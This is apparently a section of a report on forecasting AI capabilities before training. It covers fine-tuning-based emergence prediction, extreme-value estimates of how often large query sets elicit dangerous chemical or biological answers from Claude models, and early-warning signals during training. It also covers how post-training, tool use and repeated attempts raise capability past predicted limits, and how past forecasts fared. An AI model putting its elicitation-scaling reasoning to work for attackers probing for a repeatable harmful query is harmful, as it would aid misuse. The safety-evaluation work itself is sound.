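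Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves quickly with size eventually overtakes the rest. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the results better, though they call their check of this explanation superficial. If the explanation is right, even a clear trend in small models may describe a mechanism that the large model won't use.

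Very low success rates are also easy to confuse with luck. The researchers removed films whose titles are common words, because small and large models happened to produce those words about equally often. They couldn't use the method on multiple-choice tests, since a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time.

If all n attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 100,000 failures put it below about 0.003%. This bound applies to one model attempting one exercise with one prompt, and it doesn't carry over to a larger model.

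### Training small models on the task

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task can bring out an ability that prompting does not. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when larger models would show the ability without fine-tuning:

1. Take checkpoints from a small model's training run, all of which score close to chance when prompted with a few worked examples.
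2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on random samples of the task's training data, with the smallest samples often containing a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data D, find the pretraining loss E at which the score starts to rise, using the formula score = B + A × max(E − L, 0). Here L is the checkpoint's loss, B is the starting score and A is how steeply the score rises.
4. Fit a curve to the way E changes with the amount of data, E(D) = k(log D)^α + C. With more data, weaker models begin to succeed.
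5. Extend this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to show the ability.

(In practice a single calculation fits both formulas together.)

The researchers made predictions from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared them with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. When they used all the small model's checkpoints, every prediction fell within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable checkpoints to see how early they could still make the prediction.

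| Task | How far ahead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) | 1.9 times |

The paper's claim of "up to 4x" holds for two of the four tasks. On GSM8K, it holds only if the earliest success counts even though a forecast from somewhat better checkpoints narrowly failed. The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous. On the invented loss curve used earlier, lowering the loss by that much, from 2.30 to 2.20, takes 3.4 times more compute, nearly as much as the longest lead in the table. Many of the actual errors, however, were much smaller than 0.1.

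Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because no Llama 2 model that large exists.

A developer applying the method to intrusion exercises needs hundreds of worked examples of break-ins and many fine-tuning runs, and it will end up with models trained to break into networks. The method may also work badly there, since Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the learning of an ability or uncovers one that the model already has.

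The forecast predicts when a model will show an ability without fine-tuning, but the invented claim allows an outside team to fine-tune the model. The relevant threshold is therefore the one for fine-tuned models, which is lower because weaker models can show the ability after fine-tuning. A developer that used the forecast for ordinary prompting would set its limit too high.

If the small models stay at chance however much data the developer fine-tunes them on, that is better evidence that they lack the ability than a failed prompt, because fine-tuning elicits abilities more thoroughly. But the developer then has no values of E to fit, so it can't predict the loss at which the ability will appear. By contrast, a forecast that places the threshold well beyond the planned model would directly support an advance bound claim, provided that the planned model is no further ahead of the small models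 than the method has been tested.

### Estimating rare answers to many questions

A model may refuse every dangerous request in a small test and still answer one of the next 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk for an existing model by extrapolating to more queries rather than to larger models.

The evaluator collects perhaps 1,000 queries and measures each one's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities. The evaluator converts each of these probabilities p into −ln(−ln p) and fits a straight line relating the results to the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The line follows from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from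 a few decades of records.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the most effective query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, and the most effective in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by another third to 6.1 at 10,000 queries, and by another third to 4.1 at 100,000. At that point the most effective query should work about 1.7% of the time, so a criminal who found it could repeat it until it worked.

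Jones and colleagues tested this method on several Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Their line-fitting method is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is far too inaccurate to support a claim with a 2% probability of error.

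These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Testing for any useful answer required sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, more than a million in total. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the same branch of statistics with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk.

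A low forecast is evidence that more queries *of the same kind* will probably not produce the behaviour. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens if the queries change, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. A low forecast also doesn't apply to the next model. A developer could use the method on every model in its ladder and look for a trend, but would need a second law describing how the highest probabilities change with model size, which the experiments by Jones and colleagues don't provide.

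### Warnings during a training run

Signs of an ability can also appear during training, before the ability itself does. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. Induction depends on the pair of attention heads described in the previous section. The previous-token head, which attends to the previous token, forms first, so Howe used it as an early sign of induction.

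Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers on the same artificial language with different random seeds. They learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head reached a set strength about 975 steps before induction appeared, which is 15% of the steps taken to learn it. An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs just as accurately but gave only 50 steps of warning.

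Howe inferred from these runs that induction should appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the head reaches the set strength. He published this rule in his code repository before training the models that would test it, a practice called pre-registration. The forecast was right in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a new language.

To check for false alarms, Howe also trained 18 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on text without any repetition, five had only one layer, and three accompanied the first pre-registered test. None of them set off the alarm, but with so few runs the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 15% (at 95% confidence). A missed alarm is worse for safety than a false one. Induction appeared in 50 of the runs described so far, and the alarm came first in all of them, so the miss rate is probably below 6% for models like these.

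Howe then tried to break the rule and found two problems. In a language where the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, models formed the head even when they couldn't learn induction, and the alarm sounded in all ten such runs. Also requiring the model to show slight skill at copying removed these false alarms. The rule had also predicted that induction would appear a fixed number of steps after the alarm, but halving the learning rate made that gap 2.3 times longer. Howe replaced the fixed number with a ratio, in which induction appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this passed a further test on five new runs. The corrected rule gave no false alarms across a total of 33 runs that could not learn induction.

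Howe's preprint is one person's work on one ability, in tiny models that he trained on a single graphics card. The only record of the pre-registration is his own repository. The reference list has the wrong authors for the paper by Snell and colleagues, a small sign that nobody has checked the text closely. But Howe reports his failed predictions in detail and published the data and code, and the previous-token head also appeared first in public models from the Pythia and OLMo families. Baherwani and colleagues independently found that learning the right attention patterns is what holds such abilities back. The preprint is decent evidence that a warning is possible when researchers already know which mechanism an ability depends on, but nobody knows that mechanism for breaking into a network.

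Like NeuNeu's forecasts, this kind of alarm needs data from the training run itself, so it can help a developer decide when to stop but can't support a claim, made before training, that the model will stay below a limit. The alarm goes off when the model is already about 84% of the way to the ability. If the precursor hasn't formed, the ability probably won't appear in the next few hundred steps, but it could still appear later.

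Developers can sometimes predict before a run when an ability will appear. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fitted a formula for when induction appears, using 35 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The formula uses only batch size and context length, which a developer chooses in advance, and larger values of either bring induction earlier. Model size made no difference to the timing, although Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned their tasks sooner. The fit excluded models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer because induction never appeared in them. The formula therefore predicts timing only for models that learn induction, but a claim that a model will stay below a limit depends on whether the ability appears at all.

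### Steps that a dangerous task requires

If a model never completes a break-in, an evaluator can still test it on the individual steps, such as finding a flaw in a program or gaining an administrator's rights. A model might succeed at a step before it can do the whole task. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes AI companies' safety plans as relying on this idea. The companies look for "precursor" abilities and intend to stop or add protections when a model shows one.

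A model's failure at one step shows that it lacks the larger ability only if that step is required. For example, a model that can't find software flaws may still break into a system with a stolen password, so it could fail every test of flaw-finding and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that some abilities probably come in a fixed order. A model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet justify such an order rigorously, and that the problem is worst for AI systems acting on their own, which may use routes that no person would think of.

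For a claim about a future model, the precursor ability must also appear early enough. Suppose that a developer's largest model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, can't find software flaws, and the developer plans a model with 10²⁶. The ability to find flaws might appear just above 10²⁴. To rule out break-ins at 10²⁶, the developer would have to show that break-ins take at least 100 times more compute than finding flaws does. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the size of this gap, or even whether there is one, since both abilities could depend on a third factor and appear together. They want regulators to halt development when a company can't justify assumptions like these.

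Each step also has to be tested enough times, and a record of nothing but failures is weaker evidence than it seems. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a published evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each attempted a four-step task. The evaluators set up the start of each step and ran each model ten times from there. Every attempt failed.

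Forty failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as about 8.8% at each step (at 97.5% confidence). If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006% at that rate. The record then supports a claim that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. The 10-attempt figure may often be the relevant one, because an intruder who has stolen a password doesn't usually have to steal it again.

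Both numbers depend on the assumptions that the model can't skip a step or find another route, that it doesn't improve between attempts, and that the prepared situations are no harder than the ones it would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check these assumptions. They cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

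## Allowing for gains made after pretraining

A scaling law fitted to pretrained models predicts the abilities of a pretrained model, which few people will ever use in that form. Before release, the developer trains the model further by reinforcement learning, connects it to tools and lets it compute for longer on each problem. Customers and attackers then make their own improvements. One such improvement has often raised a benchmark score by as much as training with five times more compute would, so an upper limit predicted from the pretrained model alone will usually be too low.

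### Measuring a gain in units of compute

Five points on one test may mean more than five points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match an improvement obtained another way. The calculation has four steps:

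1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute at which a model without the improvement would reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates, although GPT-3 used about 20 times more training compute. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to at least 20 times more training compute. The table shows this estimate and four others from the same work.

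| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining compute | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on knowledge, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| LATS, agent software that lets a model divide up a task and learn from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times |
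| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a maths benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model as much as training it with more than 5 times the compute would, and at least seven had a gain above 20 times on some benchmark. The gain depends heavily on the task. Training a model on human examples and human preferences improved its instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would, but didn't improve its results on many standard language tests.

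These figures are out of date, since they predate the reasoning models described below, and they were rough from the start. Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers rather than running their own experiments, could often establish only a lower bound, and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also left open how large the total gain is when someone combines several methods. In one case, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text had a gain of over 67 on maths benchmarks, which rose to over 2,000 on two of them when the model also wrote many solutions and submitted the most common answer.

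The invented example of the intrusion exercises shows that a small change can push a model past a limit. The developer claimed that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would succeed less than 20% of the time. If a model needs a loss of 1.80 to succeed half the time (L₀ = 1.80), the forecast success rate is about 9%, and the claim looks safe.

| Compute-equivalent gain | Loss that would have the same effect | Predicted success |
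|---|---|---|
| none | 1.91 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.89 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.87 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.85 | 26% |
| 50 | 1.82 | 41% |

The success rate reaches 20% at a gain of about 4.7. For simplicity, the table treats a gain as exactly equivalent to extra pretraining. But reinforcement learning on intrusion exercises could raise the success rate a great deal without lowering the model's loss on ordinary text, so the relevant gain is the one measured on those exercises, and a developer can't substitute a gain measured on a maths benchmark.

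### Why GPT-5 needed less compute than GPT-4.5

Around September 2024, developers began to use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists its publications in *AI software progress*. The summary there of an August 2025 analysis describes the improvement as about as large as the one from the invention of the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. A month later, the group's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This estimate is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

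Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT generation used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. If GPT-5 had continued the trend, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than even its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search.

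Epoch AI illustrates the reason with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain could match it after the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could then surpass GPT-4.5 by spending more on post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 mainly because that would have taken too much time and too many experiments. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

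If OpenAI had assured a regulator that GPT-5 would be no more capable than GPT-4.5 because it would use less compute, the assurance would have been wrong even though the claim about compute was right. A ceiling on pretraining compute limits capability only if the claim also fixes what happens after pretraining. Post-training compute can also change quickly. Before reasoning models, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, which would close that hundredfold gap in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much longer than a year.

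The compute is hard to count. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training runs, not the experiments used to find better methods. OpenAI's total spending on research computing, which includes such experiments, was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Distillation adds another problem. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The student can then acquire abilities that would have taken far more compute to learn from ordinary text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI leaves open whether the teacher's compute should count towards the student's total. For an advance bound claim, naming the teacher is more useful than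 settling that question, because a scaling law fitted to students of one teacher is weak evidence about students of a better one. The data annex in the invented claim should therefore list every model whose outputs the developer will train on.

### Computing for longer at the time of use

A user can also use more computing power on each problem, by letting the model reason for longer or by running it many times. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured how repeated attempts affected the success rate of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, the pretrained model succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts but solved 34.0% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on maths, these figures rose to 9.9% and 51.0%.

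If each attempt had been 3.8% likely to succeed on every problem, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The problems must have differed greatly in difficulty, so a forecaster needs to know the success rate on each problem as well as the average. The figure for 1,024 attempts is the relevant one if an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, as an intruder usually can.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve a model's results over repeated attempts. On maths, the models more often became better at single attempts but solved fewer problems than before when allowed 1,024 attempts at each. An outside team with access to a model from both before and after reinforcement learning should therefore test both versions.

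Some evidence suggests that gains from longer computation follow predictable curves. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an accurate extrapolation of the error rate on a maths competition as a model's chain of thought grows longer, and the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted for repeated attempts serves a similar purpose. But the forecaster has to know how much computing the user will buy. The invented cyber claim allows $1,000 per attempt, which buys more every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for frontier models. Part of the fall came from better models, so after a year the same $1,000 would buy less than five times as much computing on an unchanged model. It would still be safer to state the budget in operations than in dollars.

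### How far reinforcement-learning results extend

If the gain from reinforcement learning followed a known curve, the developer could add it to its forecast for the pretrained model. The largest public attempt to find such a curve is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They fitted the formula

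R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with compute C. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 2 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours, a model would reach 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 20,000 and about 58% after 40,000.

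The formula, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters, closely predicted the model's performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. The estimated ceiling varied by about two percentage points either way across three runs of the same recipe.

The formula predicted the success rate on 1,000 maths problems that Khatri and colleagues had randomly set aside from the same collection as the training problems. It didn't predict the reward on the training problems or performance on new kinds of task. Khatri and colleagues also tested the model on AIME 2024, a competition for school students, and its score rose with compute, but they didn't fit a forecast to it. They say it remains an open question how well such training carries over to other tests. In runs with small batches,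 scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the success rate on the set-aside problems was still rising.

The ceiling A is an upper limit for only one recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 52% to 61%, and allowing longer answers also raised it. Some recipes that were ahead early in training had lower ceilings than the recipes they led. A developer that reported its fitted ceiling as the most its model could achieve would be assuming that nobody will improve the recipe.

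Cheng and colleagues tested extrapolation on other subjects. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, one on maths and one on maths and code. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, Khatri's formula and a straight line against the logarithm of compute often fitted the scores almost equally well, but the straight line has no ceiling. After step 200, the maths model stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off. Nobody could have predicted from the fits which model would level off, so a developer arguing for a limit would have to use the curve that predicts the higher score.

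The forecasts were reliable for maths and for average scores, but much less reliable for coding and planning. Unlike the earlier tests, these measured performance on new tasks, and the extrapolation still covered only a factor of two. Performance in the training subject was also a poor guide to performance in other subjects. On many tests, the same maths training raised the score of either Qwen or Google's Gemma and lowered the other's. A developer that plans to train on maths and code therefore can't use its maths curve to predict how much better the model will get at breaking into networks.

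### Gains that grow with scale

A developer could also apply the same reinforcement learning to every model in its ladder and measure how the gain changes with size. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, and then took models from four of the sizes and trained them on puzzles, with a reward only when every move was right. They summarised the results as

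score = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, and f(L) is the score at a reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute, C_ref. C_RL is the amount actually used. Each tenfold increase in C_RL adds g points, where g depends on the model's size N and its number of pretraining tokens T.

The first term is useful for forecasting. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning (the rank correlation was at least 0.93 in absolute value), so an accurate loss forecast can help predict the finished system. The second term makes forecasting harder, because g was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. A developer that measured the gain on lightly pretrained models and assumed the same gain for its large model would underestimate the large model. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language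 model with 1 billion parameters at 14 stages of pretraining on mostly mathematical text.

Their test puzzles were new but of the same kind as the training puzzles, so their law, like that of Khatri and colleagues, predicts performance on more of the same task. It doesn't predict a maximum score, because most of their runs were too short to show where the score would level off.

An ability that is very weak before reinforcement learning may still become useful. On hard chess puzzles, the training raised some correct moves from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of their maths model's answers used an approach absent from 16 answers by the original model. Neither result proves that the training created a new ability. If the original model uses an approach 5% of the time, 16 answers would miss it in 44% of cases. But a bound claim concerns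 what the finished system can do, regardless of where the ability came from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models that solved more problems within k attempts before reinforcement learning generally also solved more afterwards. This gives the developer another reason to count rare successes in its small models.

Two other studies of reinforcement learning suggest that a developer has to fit its own curves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), on agents that play games, reports reliable extrapolation over up to two orders of magnitude of compute. The average game score didn't change smoothly, so the researchers predicted a rating like those used for chess players. A developer whose limit is a score would still have to convert the predicted rating back into a score. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the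 value of different kinds of training data for AI agents in 21 settings. The kinds of data ranked the same in every setting, but the fitted exponents shifted by up to 0.05, and the paper treats the constants as specific to each setting.

The benefit of improvements to pretraining can depend on scale too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 3,360 in the largest models, but perhaps only 20 in models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, as Ho points out, so the figure for large models is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concluded from a review of past work that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the most important advances. A trial on small models may therefore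 miss the improvements that matter most for large ones.

### How quickly the methods improve

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as how many times less training compute is needed each year to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. *The Price of Progress* estimates about 3 by taking the fall in prices and removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared pairs of models directly and found factors from 2 to 400, with a median of around 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

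The estimates are higher when they include post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, tracked the model trained with the least compute to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. Depending on the averaging method, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year. Its forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. One commenter on the LessWrong version of the post thought the figure was too high, but that the older estimate of 3 was too low. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

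The ranges are wide because few AI models have both known training compute and scores on a common test. Some of the statistical models assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Ho reports a criticism that dropping this assumption could make the rate in one of his papers up to nine times slower.

These rates can't simply be added to a forecast, because most of them describe training a new model from scratch, and a better pretraining method doesn't improve a model that already exists. They do apply if a developer takes months to go from its ladder to the planned run and improves its recipe in that time. Once the model is finished, only progress in post-training and use can raise its score, and Ho says there is too little public data to measure that progress separately. If its rate were as low as 2 a year, the invented model would score 14% when its claim expired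 after twelve months, and at 10 a year it would score 26%.

### Restrict, forecast or expire

The developer can restrict what anyone may do to the model after training. If it keeps the parameters on its own servers, it can refuse to offer fine-tuning and limit the computing time for each request. The claim then has to cover fewer methods, and a reviewer can inspect the controls. But users can still write better prompts and run agent software on their own computers. In the 2023 estimates, those methods required no extra training and improved performance about as much as using ten times the training compute would. The restrictions also have to bind the developer, which is best placed to improve the model.

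Alternatively, the developer can forecast the gain and reduce its planned pretraining compute to match. It would apply the strongest methods it knows to the models in its ladder, estimate how the gain grows with scale, and add a margin for methods not yet invented. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a "safety buffer". In the invented example, a developer that expects a total gain of 10 could use at most about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, less than half of what it had planned. With a gain of 50, the limit would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even these figures assume that the developer knows the loss curve and L₀ exactly.

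If the claim is valid for a shorter period, the forecast has to cover fewer unknown methods. At a steady rate of a factor of 10 per year, the gain over three months would be a factor of about 1.8. But progress is not that steady, and a new method as useful as reasoning training could invalidate the claim within weeks. The developer should therefore also promise to retest the model when a major new method appears, even if the claim has not yet expired.

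All of this changes if the developer releases the parameters. A licence that forbids fine-tuning won't stop a criminal, and fine-tuning is cheap. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so fine-tuning a model of that size would typically cost less than $500,000, and sometimes less than $5,000. The forecast would have to allow even for distillation from teacher models that don't exist yet, and an expiry date wouldn't remove any copies.

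An old model may matter less as newer ones become available, because an attacker might prefer a newer model to an improved old one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier capability will be widely available through open models in less than a year. A false claim about the old model would then do less harm, though it would still be false. A developer that isn't sure whether it will release the parameters could limit its advance claim to use on its own servers, and commit to making a separate claim before any release.

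## How forecasts from earlier models have turned out

A reviewer judging a forecast will want to know how often similar forecasts have been right. Some researchers have published forecasts and then waited for the results. Others have run backtests, giving a forecasting method only past data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Forecasts have been accurate for loss and fairly accurate for average scores over many tasks. They have been much less accurate for single tasks, and least accurate for the ability to break into computer networks, which the strongest models of 2026 acquired faster than the British government's evaluators expected.

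### GPT-4's loss and programming scores

The best-known forecasts about a particular large model are OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. On a graph, the actual loss lies very close to the prediction, but OpenAI gives no figure for the error. Outsiders can't refit the curve, as they can for Marin's Delphi forecast, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret.

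OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval's 164 problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. For a group of problems, it fitted

−average of ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k come from the fit. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

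The 15 missing problems matter most when a developer has to show, before training, what its model will be unable to do. The developer then needs forecasts for exactly the problems that its small models hardly ever solve.

A model's average pass rate can also be higher than a forecast of the average logarithm seems to imply. Suppose the predicted average for two problems is ln 0.5. A model that solves each problem half the time matches this prediction, with an average pass rate of 50%. So does a model that always solves one problem and solves the other a quarter of the time, with an average pass rate of 62.5%. If the prediction is right, the average pass rate can't be below 50%, but it can be well above. An accurate forecast of this kind therefore gives only a minimum for the average pass rate, and a claim that the model will stay below a limit requires a maximum.

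OpenAI predicted the loss shortly after the training run began and registered the HumanEval predictions before the run ended. Both would have been too late under a rule requiring forecasts before training, but OpenAI used no results from the run and could apparently have made them earlier. It wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training future large models.

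### A downward trend that reversed

OpenAI's report also includes a case in which the results of smaller models suggested the wrong forecast. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 95% chance of losing $100 and a 5% chance of winning $20, and wins. The bet was still a mistake, because it loses $94 on average. Before this question, the model sees several solved examples. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, every good bet in the examples wins and every bad bet loses, so a model could get all of them right by looking only at the outcome. The same method gives the wrong answer to the question itself, because there a bad bet wins.

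OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they grew, perhaps because the larger ones were better at picking up the misleading pattern. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast that extended the decline would have been far too low.

Like the results from Zhao and colleagues' counting models, GPT-4's result on Hindsight Neglect shows that a developer can't assume an ability will keep weakening as its models grow. But OpenAI chose that task to illustrate that some abilities are hard to predict, so the result doesn't show how often trends reverse.

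### Extrapolating from released models

Few forecasters can afford to train a series of increasingly large models, so many use the published scores of models that companies have released. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarise it as finding that compute predicts the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. When Owen extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was about 6 percentage points for the overall score on a hard subset of BIG-Bench and about 18 points for single tasks.

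If forecast errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an upper limit that the score should exceed only 2% of the time has to be about 15 points above the best estimate for the overall score and about 46 points above it for a single task. A developer that expected its model to solve 10% of the intrusion exercises could then claim only that it would solve less than 56%. Averaging over many tasks cancels much of the error in an overall score, but this doesn't help when the limit is on one dangerous ability.

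Since compute alone does not identify a model's curve, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, described each model by a few shared capability factors instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many released models on standard benchmarks. They used 77 models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.
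2. Find a few weighted combinations of these scores that account for most of the differences between models. One factor, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%.
3. Fit an S-curve from the factors to the score on a harder task, using only the weaker models.
4. Put a stronger model's factors into the curve to predict its score.

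Within a family, each factor rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × ln C + ν

S is the factor, and θ and ν differ between families. Models with the same factors should do about equally well on the harder task, whoever trained them.

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and tested them on 30 models above that level, with up to 75 times more compute. The predictions were accurate on tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, even though many of the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. With so many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The researchers also registered their fitted curves in May 2024. When they checked the curves in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405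 billion parameters, the curves predicted their performance well.

Researchers were able to predict how much writing out reasoning would improve better models' performance on GSM8K, based on the gains of models no larger than Llama 2 7B. This is encouraging for developers that need to forecast elicitation gains, but it covers only one well-known technique.

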